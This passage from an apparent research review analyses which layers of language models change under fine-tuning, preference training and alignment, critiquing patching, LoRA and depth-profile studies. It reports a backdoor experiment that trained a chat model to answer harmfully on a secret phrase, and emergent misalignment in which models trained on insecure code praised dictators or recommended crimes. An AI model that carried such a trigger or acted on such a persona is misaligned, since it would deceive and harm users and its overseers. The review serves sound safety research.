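| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best middle block | Relative depth of that block |
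|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | 0.2–0.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | 0.2–0.8 |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | 0.2–0.6 |

Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 22 percent in the 13B model and 25 percent in the 32B model. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for training all layers.

These results are compatible with the depth profile because the two experiments measure different things. The profile shows where hidden states end up different when every layer can change. The LoRA experiment shows where a limited number of new parameters helps most. In the toy network, a change of 0.4 at layer 1 produced a final difference of 1.4. To get the same result by changing only layer 3, training would have to make that layer add the whole 1.4. Likewise, an update in the middle of a language model can use everything the later layers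 already do. An update in the last few layers can do little more than change how the model turns a nearly finished result into words, which doesn't help much with a mathematics problem.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues give no error bars, and the best block differs from model to model. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 problems, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the three-point gains in the larger models could be due to chance. The 9.5-point gain in the 7B model is too large to be chance, although a repeated training run might give a different figure. Oddly, the 32B model's best score is lower than the 7B model's. Something in the training or scoring may have limited the results as much as the choice of layers did.

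A finer test also casts doubt on the recommended range of 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers trained each tenth of OLMo2-13B's layers separately and tested the result on ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 45.0 percent for the first tenth to 47.7 for the fifth, returned to 45.0 for the seventh and fell to 38.2 for the last. The eighth tenth, still inside the recommended range, scored 42.2 percent, below the first. The useful region therefore seems to end near 0.6. ToxiGen is usually a yes-or-no test, and if it was here, none of these versions did better than guessing.

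Zhao and colleagues also replaced blocks of the base model with the corresponding blocks from the SFT model. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The largest of these changes amounts to about 42 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. They suggest that the effects are small because the two models are so similar. MMLU also mainly tests knowledge from pretraining, so it is a poor way to locate what SFT added.

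Most of the other tasks test mathematics, programming or knowledge too, so the best block for them may not be the best for refusals. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman's LoRA safety training also gave the best trade-off in a middle block.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, found a similar advantage for earlier layers when they continued pretraining Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese text. Training the first half of the network and freezing the second gave 29.4 percent on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test. Training all layers gave 26.6 percent, and training only the second half gave 25.4. But C-Eval has four options per question, so all three models were close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

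### How a late peak can arise

Hidden states can differ most in the last layers even if training changed every layer equally. Suppose that the changed weights of each layer add a difference of 1, always in the same direction, and that each layer also amplifies the difference it receives by 5 percent:

d(l+1) = 1.05 · d(l) + 1

The difference starts at zero and reaches 9.5 after 8 layers, 23.7 after 16, 44.5 after 24 and 75.3 after 32. Without amplification it would still rise steadily, from 8 after 8 layers to 32 after 32. Whether the relative difference also rises depends on how fast the hidden states grow.

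A second possibility is that training changes late layers more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the network. This explanation is incomplete for models trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a weight with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. How far a weight moves depends more on whether its successive gradients have the same sign. If late layers move further under Adam, the reason may be that their gradients are more consistent.

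The peak could also arise because the last layers turn hidden states into particular words, and fine-tuning often changes which words the model is most likely to produce. In that case, the last layers' outputs would change most even if every layer's weights moved by the same proportion.

### 240 fine-tuning runs

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested whether update size explains the pattern, using 240 runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most are transformers, including GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, which predict the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing words. The study also includes Mamba and RWKV, which are other kinds of network.

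The runs trained on text from Wikipedia, and none of them was alignment training. Some continued the model's original pretraining objective, and others used a variant in which the model restores missing stretches of text. The rest used SimCSE or Barlow Twins, two contrastive objectives that train a model to give two noisy copies of a sentence similar representations.

Billa recorded hidden states for 290 fixed inputs before and after training, at seven relative depths from 0.10 to 1.00, and averaged them over tokens. The main measure is the Procrustes distance

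Δ = ‖X − YR‖

X and Y hold the states before and after training. Billa first subtracts each set's mean and scales each matrix to a size of 1. R is the rotation that then brings the two sets as close together as possible. The distance ranges from 0, when the sets differ only by a rotation, to √2, about 1.41. Like CKA, it ignores any vector that training adds to every state.

The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven distances is positive if the change grows toward the output. It was positive in 189 of the 190 runs without the special control described below. The exception, a code model trained with Barlow Twins, had a slope of −0.03.

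The training settings in some of these runs were bound to make the late layers change more. In 38 of them, Billa used lower learning rates for lower layers, so the bottom layer of a 24-layer model had about 30 percent of the top layer's learning rate. In another 38, Billa froze the bottom half of the network. But the slope was also positive in 113 of the remaining 114 runs, so these settings cannot explain the pattern.

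The shape of the profile varied much more than its direction. The last of the seven depths accounted for about 98 percent of the total change in CKA in GPT-2 medium and practically all of it in OPT-125m, but only 47 percent in Pythia-160m and 41 percent in BERT-base. The profile also tended to be steeper when the new objective's gradients differed more from those of pretraining. In GPT-2, the slope averaged 0.47 when training continued with next-token prediction and 0.87 with SimCSE. Billa did not test the slope for SFT, which also uses next-token prediction but trains on dialogues instead of general text.

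### Fixing the size of every layer's update

To remove differences in update size, Billa rescaled each layer's change after every training step:

new weights = old weights + 0.001 · (‖old weights‖ / ‖step‖) · step

The equal-step control rescales each layer's step to 0.1 percent of the length of the layer's weights while keeping the step's direction. For two layers whose weights both have length 100, steps of 0.02 and 0.4 would both become 0.1. If late layers change most only because they receive larger updates, the slope of change with depth should disappear under this control.

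The results for next-token prediction were mixed:

| Model | Block type | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In a sequential block, the MLP receives the attention part's output, while in a parallel block, both parts receive the same input and the layer adds their outputs. Among the small models, the slope grew under the control in the two with sequential blocks and shrank or vanished in the two with parallel blocks. The pattern reversed at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, where the slope grew in Pythia, which has parallel blocks, and shrank by more than half in OPT, which has sequential blocks. Block type therefore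 does not explain the difference at both sizes. It is also unclear whether size is responsible, because each larger model had only one equal-step run.

The contrastive objectives gave less consistent results. With SimCSE, the slope fell to about zero or turned negative in all four small models in the table, going from 0.849 to −0.006 in GPT-2. Billa attributes this to the early layers, which normally receive almost no gradient from these objectives. The control forces these layers to move as far as every other layer, so much of their movement is noise.

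### Inside the GPT-2 and Pythia slopes

The distances behind the slopes make the contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia less clear-cut:

| Relative depth | GPT-2, standard | GPT-2, equal-step | Pythia-160m, standard | Pythia-160m, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 0.373 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.805 |
| 0.40 | 0.049 | 0.179 | 0.088 | 0.956 |
| 0.60 | 0.068 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.881 |
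| 0.75 | 0.105 | 0.261 | 0.124 | 0.767 |
| 0.90 | 0.147 | 0.308 | 0.160 | 0.702 |
| 1.00 | 0.795 | 1.07 | 0.278 | 0.479 |

In Pythia, the distance rose to 0.956 at a relative depth of 0.40 and then fell by half. A straight line fitted to this rise and fall has a slope of zero, even though the layers changed by different amounts.

The control also disturbed Pythia far more than standard training did, although Billa chose the step size to produce about the same total change. At a depth of 0.40, the distance was nearly 11 times as large as in the standard run. The late slope may therefore have vanished partly because the middle layers moved so far, and a smaller fixed step might give a different profile.

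In GPT-2, most of the slope comes from the last measurement. Without it, the slopes would be about 0.09 for standard training and 0.11 for the equal-step run. The jump at the end could be a real change in the last layers, but the way distance is measured may contribute to it. At intermediate layers, a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate the distance and hide changes in the others. Common libraries return the last hidden state after the final normalisation, which rescales it. If Billa used that state, the last point is not fully comparable with the other six.

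Where the slope remains, update size cannot be its only cause. Billa interprets this as evidence that the depth profile partly reflects how the model organises its representations. But accumulation could also produce the slope, because equal changes at every layer can add up to a difference that grows with depth. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the changed-weights term at each layer, as Nuti and colleagues do.

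Billa also tested whether the layers that change most are the best place for LoRA. In BERT-base, trained to fill in missing words, LoRA in those layers gave a final loss of 2.44, compared with 2.31 for randomly chosen layers and 2.26 for the same number of parameters spread over all layers (lower is better). In Mamba, the layers that changed most usually did better than random ones, but using all layers was better still. These results support Zhao and colleagues' claim that a large change does not mark the best place to train, but not their claim that concentrating the parameters in one block beats spreading them out.

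### Alignment compared with late pretraining

Billa's results suggest that a late peak is common to many kinds of training. Ruscio and Thompson reached a similar conclusion about the direction of weight changes. For a matrix W that turns an input a into an output Wa, the gradient of the loss is a sum over tokens t:

gradient = Σ δₜ aₜᵀ

Here δₜ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output at token t. The query and key matrices read from the residual stream, so their inputs aₜ are normalised hidden states. Hidden states vary mostly along a few main directions, so the gradients of these matrices do too, whatever the training objective. The matrices that write into the residual stream can only change in directions determined by δₜ, which depends on the objective and how far training has progressed.

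For each matrix, Ruscio and Thompson calculated the share of the weight change that lies in 50 chosen directions of the residual stream, then divided it by the share expected by chance. Across 14 comparisons of base and aligned models, this ratio averaged 2.08 for the query and key matrices, measured in the main directions of their inputs. It averaged only 1.10 for the matrices that write to the residual stream, measured in the 50 directions that most strongly affect the vocabulary scores. They call this pattern read-write asymmetry. The tendency is modest because, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, a ratio of 2 means that only 2.4 percent of the squared change lies in those 50 directions.

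To see whether alignment causes the asymmetry, Ruscio and Thompson measured the weight changes over the last 15,000 steps of pretraining in Pythia-410M. The query and key matrices scored 3.30, so the pattern was present without alignment training. They also trained copies of the finished model for 128 steps on ordinary text, with SFT or with DPO. The query and key matrices scored 6.91 with ordinary text, 3.52 with SFT and 3.74 with DPO, while the writing matrices scored 1.42 in all three cases. They conclude that the pattern depends on when in training the update happens, not on its objective. Around step 1,000 of pretraining, gradients point strongly toward the directions that control the vocabulary scores, but by this later stage they no longer do.

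The DPO test is weak because the short run did not reliably make the model prefer the better answers. A Mistral model trained with a contrastive objective is also an exception to the rule. It scored 1.71 on the writing measure, so the objective can matter even late in training.

These values are averages over all layers, so they cannot show whether alignment acts early or late. They are still evidence against one explanation of the late peak, that alignment mainly changed word choice by adding directly to the scores of certain words. If it had, the writing matrices should have changed more along the directions that control those scores. But a strong effect confined to the last few layers could disappear in the average.

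In Ruscio and Thompson's results for OLMo-2-7B, the query and key value was 1.71 from the base model to the SFT model and 1.70 from the base model to the DPO model, but 2.67 from the SFT model to the DPO model. Comparing only the base and final models would therefore have missed how different the DPO update was, and a depth profile that spans both stages could have the same problem.

### Predicting the important layers before fine-tuning

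Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* that a model's state before fine-tuning can indicate which layers will matter. They calculated CKA between each layer and its neighbours in the original model, using the last token of each input. A low value means the hidden states change quickly at that depth. After fine-tuning, they restored the original weights of a few consecutive layers at a time and measured how much the test loss rose.

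In four Llama chat models and Phi-3, restoring the layers with the lowest CKA tended to do the most damage. The rank correlations between CKA and the loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97 across five fine-tuning datasets. The ranking of layers was fairly similar across datasets, so the researchers call these critical layers "data-oblivious".

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the hidden states changed most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15. Layers 8 to 14 are almost entirely within the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues reported for the same model, and far from the late peak in the depth profiles. Liu and colleagues describe the critical layers as the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, but their test measures how much the tuned model depends on the new weights, not how much the weights changed. Restoring a middle layer also changes the input to every later layer, which may make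 middle layers look more important than late ones.

Removing the main direction of variation from the hidden states at layer 12 mostly changed the format of answers to multiple-choice questions, and 87 percent of the answers kept their meaning. The same kind of edit at layer 6 or 20 did not affect the final answers. At least part of the answer's format therefore depends on the middle layers, although one might expect the last layers to determine it.

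Freezing experiments support the importance of these layers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to give harmful answers whenever a request contained a secret phrase. When they trained all layers, this worked on 35 percent of test requests. Freezing the five layers with the highest CKA lowered the rate to 17.7 percent, and freezing the five with the lowest CKA lowered it to 9 percent. The choice of layers mattered, but freezing the high-CKA layers, which were supposedly less important, still gave about two thirds as much protection.

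The method did not work for the base version of Llama-2-7B, where the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. It can help predict how an already aligned model will respond to more fine-tuning, but there is no evidence that it can predict where alignment training will act in a base model.

### What a late peak justifies

A late peak means that, on the inputs tested, the two models' hidden states differ most near the output. This makes the late layers useful for detecting whether someone has fine-tuned a model. A late peak is not good evidence that the training taught the model to be safe or helpful, because training on Wikipedia text usually produces one too.

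A matched control could show whether alignment adds anything to the usual profile. Researchers would train a second copy of the base model on ordinary text, using the same optimiser and number of steps as for the aligned model, and compare the two models' profiles. If only the aligned model had an unusually steep rise at the answer position, alignment would be a plausible cause. Researchers would also match the overall size of the change, because Billa's Pythia results suggest that a larger disturbance can alter the shape of the profile.

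The depth profile alone would not show that the late layers' new weights are responsible for an effect. Zhou recommends that researchers who attribute an effect to late layers also run the tuned late layers on the base model's earlier states. If the effect disappears, it also depends on changes in earlier layers, even if those changes look small in the depth profile.

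## Swapping activations and training one block at a time

To find which layers make a tuned model favour the answers people prefer, researchers have either patched hidden states from the tuned model into its base model or let preference training change only one block of layers. Experiments of both kinds have pointed to the middle layers, but the two methods measure different things.

### Patching preferences into a base model

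A patching study from October 2025 used Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers. The researcher took 80 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better reply of each pair. The measure was how strongly a model favours that reply:

margin = log p(preferred reply | prompt) − log p(rejected reply | prompt)

The researcher ran the base model on each pair, replaced its hidden states at one layer with those of the Instruct version, and recorded how much the margin rose. The rise was largest near layer 8, while patches in early and late layers had little effect. The researcher concluded that alignment is concentrated in a few middle layers.

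The study's text describes the training it examined as supervised, but a figure label mentions DPO. According to NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for Llama 3.2, Meta used several rounds of training, each with SFT, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several generated answers) and DPO. The comparison therefore captures their combined effect.

The study's control experiments are weak. In one, the researcher patched the base model's own states back into it, which cannot change anything if the code works. In another, the researcher replaced the states with Gaussian noise, and the margin barely changed on average. Noise should disturb the predictions for individual pairs, so an average change near zero may hide large changes in opposite directions. The researcher also mixed the two models' states in varying proportions and found that the margin rose with the tuned model's share. The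 unpatched and fully patched runs had already given the end points of this curve, so only its shape between them is new.

Neither control rules out an effect of reply length. Suppose a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01, and the preferred reply has 50 tokens and the rejected one 80. If the study summed log-probabilities over tokens, the margin would rise by 0.3 even though the patch had nothing to do with quality. Dividing each reply's log-probability by its length would test for this.

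### What patching a whole layer measures

Patching every token's hidden state after layer l is the same as stitching the tuned model's embedding and first l layers to the base model's remaining layers. The resulting hybrid changes the margin by

P(l) = margin(tuned layers 1 to l, base layers l+1 to L) − margin(base)

At l = 0, the hybrid differs from the base model only in its embedding. At l = L, all layers come from the tuned model, and only the final normalisation and unembedding come from the base model. P(L) should therefore be close to the whole difference in margin between the two models.

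Laubrock checked hybrids of this kind with none or all of the layers exchanged, and d′ was within 0.05 of the corresponding original model's in 15 of 16 cases. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which patches between two runs of one model, leaves out the final layer because patching the answer token there is almost the same as reading out the other run's scores.

A high P(l) therefore shows that the changes in layers 1 to l, taken together, have a large effect. It does not show that layer l contributes anything. The difference between adjacent layers is more informative:

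P(l) − P(l−1)

The two hybrids in this subtraction differ only in whether layer l has its tuned or base weights. Summed over all layers, the results equal P(L) − P(0), so they divide the effect among the layers.

In the toy network, where training changed only layer 1 and the outcome is the final value of r, they give the right answer:

| After layer | Difference in hidden state | P(l) | P(l) − P(l−1) |
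|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

The hidden states diverge most at layer 3, and patching works equally well at all three layers, but only layer 1 has a nonzero increment.

The increments still depend on the order of replacement. Suppose a preference appears only if training has changed both layer 5 and layer 10. Patching tuned states into the base model has no effect until layer 10, so the whole effect is attributed to layer 10. Patching base states into the tuned model removes the preference from layer 5 onward, so the whole effect is attributed to layer 5. Agreement between the two directions is better evidence for a location than a result from either direction alone.

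### The fall after layer 8

If the October 2025 study replaced the states of all tokens, its result is hard to reconcile with this account. The effect after layer 16 should then be close to the whole difference between the models. If that effect was small, the Instruct model hardly favoured the preferred replies more than the base model did, and the peak near layer 8 would be a property of the hybrid alone.

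Besides the Apertus hybrid that scored below both of its parents, Laubrock built one that scored above both, with a d′ of 0.73. It combined the SFT model's first layer with the base model's other 31 layers. On a factual task that training had hardly affected, the hybrids scored close to their parents, so stitching does not disturb every judgment. But that task was also much easier for the models, and small disturbances matter more when performance is near chance.

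A simpler explanation is that the patch covered only some of the tokens, although the study describes its method as layer-wide, which suggests all of them. The choice of tokens matters because the probability of each word in a reply depends on the final state at the token before it. If the researcher patched only the prompt, a patch at an early layer can affect the entire reply, because many later layers can still attend to the prompt, while a patch after the last layer can change only the first word. Patching only the last token of the reply would have no effect at any depth, because no later word remains to be scored.

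Laubrock's patches show such a fall. Replacing the base Apertus model's states with the SFT model's at the tokens of the text being judged lowered d′ from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33 at layers 2 to 12, but had no effect from layer 14 onward. By then, the states of later tokens apparently already contained the information they used from the text. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, replacing the states of all prompt tokens at layer 35 of a 40-layer Qwen model removed 80 percent of the change in the answer, while replacing only the answer token's state removed 5 percent.

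The October 2025 study also reports that patching base states into the tuned model had minimal effect, and presents this as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction. In a hybrid, this means that the tuned model's upper layers still produce the preference when they run on the base model's states. Changes above the cut would then be enough to produce the preference, which is evidence against a bottleneck in the middle.

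Zhou measured how much more the tuned upper layers achieve on tuned states than on base states. This quantity equals the loss from patching base states into the tuned model minus the gain from patching tuned states into the base model. The asymmetry in Llama-3.2-1B, where the loss is near zero and the gain is positive, would make it negative. Zhou found positive averages in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, at every cut from a relative depth of 0.4 to the final layer, with an average of 1.80 at half depth and 0.34 at the final layer. Zhou scored a single token in larger models, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but the asymmetry is evidently not a general feature of instruction tuning.

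### The regression and the low-rank patch

The same study used LASSO regression to find the layers whose hidden states best predict the gain in margin. For each pair, x is the standardised distance between the two models' states at a layer and y is the gain, with its mean subtracted. LASSO chooses the coefficients b that minimise

Σ (y − Σ b(l) · x(l))² + λ Σ |b(l)|

The outer sum in the first term runs over pairs, and the other sums run over layers. The penalty λ sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and only a few layers kept a nonzero coefficient. The study presents this as further evidence of localisation.

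However, layer 8 had a coefficient of −0.18, so with the other layers held fixed, pairs whose states differed more at layer 8 gained less. This is compatible with the patching result, because a patch can help on average even if larger differences go with smaller gains, but it does not support the idea that larger changes at layer 8 produce stronger preferences. Distances at neighbouring layers are usually highly correlated, and LASSO tends to pick one of several correlated predictors more or less arbitrarily. With 80 pairs, LASSO might select other layers or reverse the sign on a slightly different sample. Distance also does not measure the direction in which a state moved.

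A low-rank version of the patch, which keeps only a few directions of variation, had nearly the full effect. The study reports the share of variance this version keeps as 15 percent in one place and 98.6 percent in another. The result is unsurprising if 98.6 percent is right, because the patch left out almost nothing. If 15 percent is right, the result would be interesting, because most of the difference between the models' states would be irrelevant to the preference. The figures might describe different matrices, such as the states themselves and the differences between them.

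The small sample also limits the rank. Each of the 80 pairs gives one difference vector, so together they span at most 80 dimensions, while the model's hidden states have 2,048, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. A few directions may therefore be enough for these pairs but not for preferences in general.

### Patching weights instead of activations

A component can matter in a patching experiment because it gathers signals from earlier layers, even if training did not change the component. To avoid this problem, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied the weights of single attention heads and MLP neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They measured how far each copy moved the hidden state at a chosen layer toward a direction associated with following instructions.

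They found likely sources of the change in shallow layers, while attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed the signal. So a peak in the middle layers of an activation-patching experiment could reflect changes made in shallower layers. But this order depends partly on the choice of measure, because copying a component above the chosen layer cannot affect the state at that layer. The test can therefore only find sources below it.

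### Preference training in one third of the layers

The second kind of intervention limits where training can change the weights. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) used DPO to train LoRA adapters on the first, middle or last third of a model's layers. The paper's conclusions changed considerably between its first version (October 2025) and its second (October 2026).

The first version used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. A judge model compared answers from each block-trained model with those from a model trained with DPO in all layers. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate over both models.

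| Trained block | Grammar | Coherence | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Middle third | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Last third | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that training the lower layers improves grammar and training the upper layers improves factuality and logic. The table does not support this split, since training the last third of the layers gave the best grammar score too. The grammar scores are also suspicious, because all-layer DPO beat the starting model by 0.62 and every block-trained model then beat all-layer DPO by a similar amount. If the judge always saw the answers in the same order, it may have favoured the first one.

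The second version drops the claim about specialised blocks and uses the block names only as labels for depth. Chen and colleagues excluded the earlier training runs from the main results after finding a flaw in how those runs split text into tokens. The new experiments cover Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The judges now see the answers in both orders. The paper recommends the middle layers as a practical starting point that researchers should check for each model.

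### Overlapping windows

Chen and colleagues trained eight overlapping windows of layers in each of two models, using 10,000 preference pairs and three random seeds per window. They measured the DPO loss on held-out pairs:

loss = −log σ( β · [g(preferred) − g(rejected)] )

Here g is the change in a reply's log-probability since the start of training, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. Before training, g is zero for both replies, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The table shows each window's reduction in loss as a fraction of the reduction from training all layers. Layers are numbered from 0.

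| Qwen2.5-7B window | Share of all-layer gain | Llama-3.1-8B window | Share of all-layer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 7% | 0–10 | 60% |
| 3–11 | 20% | 3–13 | 90% |
| 6–14 | 45% | 6–16 | 97% |
| 9–17 | 70% | 9–19 | 91% |
| 10–18 | 85% | 11–21 | 79% |
| 13–21 | 94% | 14–24 | 53% |
| 16–24 | 64% | 17–27 | 28% |
| 19–27 | 41% | 21–31 | 30% |

Both models have a broad region that works well, but at different depths. The best window covers relative depths of about 0.50 to 0.79 in Qwen and 0.22 to 0.53 in Llama, so the two barely overlap. In Llama, even the first 11 layers did twice as well as the last 11.

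Training all layers used about three times as many parameters as training only the middle third, so Chen and colleagues also trained all layers with the same number of parameters as the middle third. This achieved 40 percent of the full gain in Qwen and 64 percent in Llama, while training only the middle third achieved 85 and 79 percent. But training was short, and Qwen's loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.674 even when all layers were trained, so the ranking may partly reflect which layers learn fastest.

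The advantage was much less clear in the models' answers. In a blind study with 120 prompts per model, people compared answers after all-layer training with answers after training one selected window of layers (10–18 in Qwen and 9–19 in Llama). They preferred the all-layer answers slightly more often for both models, but the differences could be due to chance. They read Chinese machine translations of the English answers, which may have hidden differences in style. Two judge models preferred all-layer training for Llama.

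An exploratory run on another dataset, HelpSteer2, shows that behaviour scores can be misleading when training does little. Training the last third of Qwen left the DPO loss at 0.6929, almost where it started. A judge model gave the resulting model 3.05, compared with 2.88 for the one trained in the middle third and 3.07 for the untrained model. Training the last third apparently scored higher than training the middle third because the model had barely learned anything from data that made its answers worse. This could also explain some of the last third's advantage in the paper's first version, where all-layer DPO had lowered coherence.

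### Why a sufficient block may not be where training acts

The window results show that changing only one block can be enough to reach a certain loss, but not that training makes the change there when it can update every layer. In Llama, the non-overlapping windows 0–10 and 11–21 achieve 60 and 79 percent of the all-layer gain. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the blocks are partly interchangeable, and the figures cannot be each block's share of what ordinary training does. The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' mid-block runs, which used SFT.

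*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raises a similar objection to studies that confirm a location by editing the model there. A successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best one to edit.

Models that learn the same outputs can divide the work differently across their layers. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in one of four formats, such as JSON or XML. In each pair, one model received the format request in ordinary words and the other received it as a made-up code. Both complied at least 99.8 percent of the time, but the upper layers of the model trained on codes depended more on changes in its lower layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

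To find where ordinary training acts, researchers have to train all layers and then undo the change in one block at a time. Chen and colleagues trained all layers with LoRA, then switched off the updates in one third of the layers, or in all but one third. A judge model, Qwen3-Max, scored the answers.

| Model and block | Loss gain kept with only this block | Change in judged quality without it |
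|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first third | 15.7% | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middle third | 76.5% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, last third | 29.1% | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first third | 49.7% | −0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle third | 64.5% | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last third | 12.7% | +0.02 |

The middle third contributed most to the loss in both models. This is better evidence about ordinary training than the window experiment provides, because every layer had been free to change. However, the first third mattered most for the quality of Llama's answers, and it is the only third in the table with a clear effect. The location therefore depends on whether one measures the training objective or the answers.

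A finer comparison suggests that the boundary between thirds is part of the reason. Switching off layers 9 to 19 of Llama lowered quality by 0.26, but switching off layers 11 to 21 lowered it by only 0.03. The two blocks differ only in layers 9, 10, 20 and 21. Layers 9 and 10, which belong to the first third, are the most likely cause, although the remaining updates may also interact differently.

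These LoRA runs trained only attention matrices. Zong and colleagues found that copying a safety-trained model's MLP weights transferred far more refusals than copying its attention weights. Preference training that can also change the MLPs may therefore act at different depths from those seen in these runs.

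## Fine-tuning on insecure code: where alignment is lost

Further fine-tuning can undo alignment training, and researchers have compared hidden states layer by layer to look for where this happens. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. This did not happen after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code requested for teaching purposes.

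*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20 percent for GPT-4o and 4.7 percent for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The GPT-4o rate comes from eight selected questions. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

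*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusal, in which a model only becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. It describes the reason for emergent misalignment's broad effect as still contested. One explanation is that the new training erodes alignment and the base model's behaviour returns. Another is that the training strengthens a "persona", a way of representing a malicious or reckless speaker that the model already had.

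### An alignment direction at every layer

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes alignment. The study compares three versions of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the Instruct model, and the Instruct model after this fine-tuning.

All three models read the same programming requests and insecure answers. At each layer l, Giordani took the hidden states at the first 64 tokens of the answer and joined them into one vector z of 64 × 5,120 numbers. With μ as the average of z over all examples, the alignment direction is

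v(l) = μ_instruct(l) − μ_base(l)

Each model m then gets a score for how far its states lie along this direction:

s_m(l) = average of z_m(l) · v(l) / ‖v(l)‖

The same data define the direction and test it, so the Instruct model always scores exactly ‖v(l)‖ higher than the base model, and only the third model's position is informative. In the early layers, the third model's score stayed close to the Instruct model's. From around layer 30, a relative depth of about 0.47, it moved toward the base model's. Giordani connects this shift to the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues found, although those layers end before the midpoint in the Llama models.

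The paper plots the scores but doesn't quantify how much of the shift disappeared. The raw scores also make early losses hard to see if the distance between the base and Instruct models grows with depth. Suppose this distance is 1 at layer 10 and 20 at layer 60. Losing 30 percent of it would lower the score by 0.3 at layer 10 and by 6 at layer 60, so the loss would seem to begin late. Dividing each score by ‖v(l)‖ would remove this effect.

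A model's score can fall without the model becoming more like the base model overall. In two dimensions, let the base state be (0, 0), the Instruct state (1, 0) and the fine-tuned state (0.5, 3). The fine-tuned state scores halfway between the other two, but it is about 3 units away from both.

### Lost values or lost chat style

The alignment direction includes everything that differs between the base and Instruct models on these texts, such as tone, format and confidence. The fine-tuning answers contain only code, so training on them could move the model away from its chat style whether or not the code is secure.

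Giordani repeated the projections on other datasets, including harmless programming tasks and truthful answers to general questions. The pattern was similar on harmless and harmful text. Giordani takes this as a sign that the erosion is general, but a loss of chat style would produce the same result.

The models' output probabilities have the same ambiguity. On a sample answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans, the base and misaligned models both gave the text a higher probability than the Instruct model did. But they also did so on harmless text, as the average log-probabilities of 400 answers per dataset show:

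| Answers | Instruct | Base | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | −105 | −50 | −18 |
| Toxic | −235 | −171 | −165 |
| Ordinary instructions | −124 | −95 | −82 |
| Truthful | −77 | −43 | −34 |

The Instruct model gives less probability to both truthful and toxic answers, perhaps because it concentrates its predictions on its own style. The entropy of the misaligned model's predictions was closer to the Instruct model's than to the base model's in all nine datasets that Giordani tested, so by this measure the misaligned model had not returned to the base model's state.

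Giordani also reports that insecure code and the educational version produce opposing gradients, even though the answers are identical. This opposition comes partly from the calculation, which subtracts the average of all gradients before comparing them. When the two groups are the same size, this subtraction always makes their averages exact opposites. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

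Without this subtraction, Nadaf measured how much the first training step on each dataset would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Across 75 groups of prompts, the effects of the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. Insecure code had the stronger effect, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect they shared.

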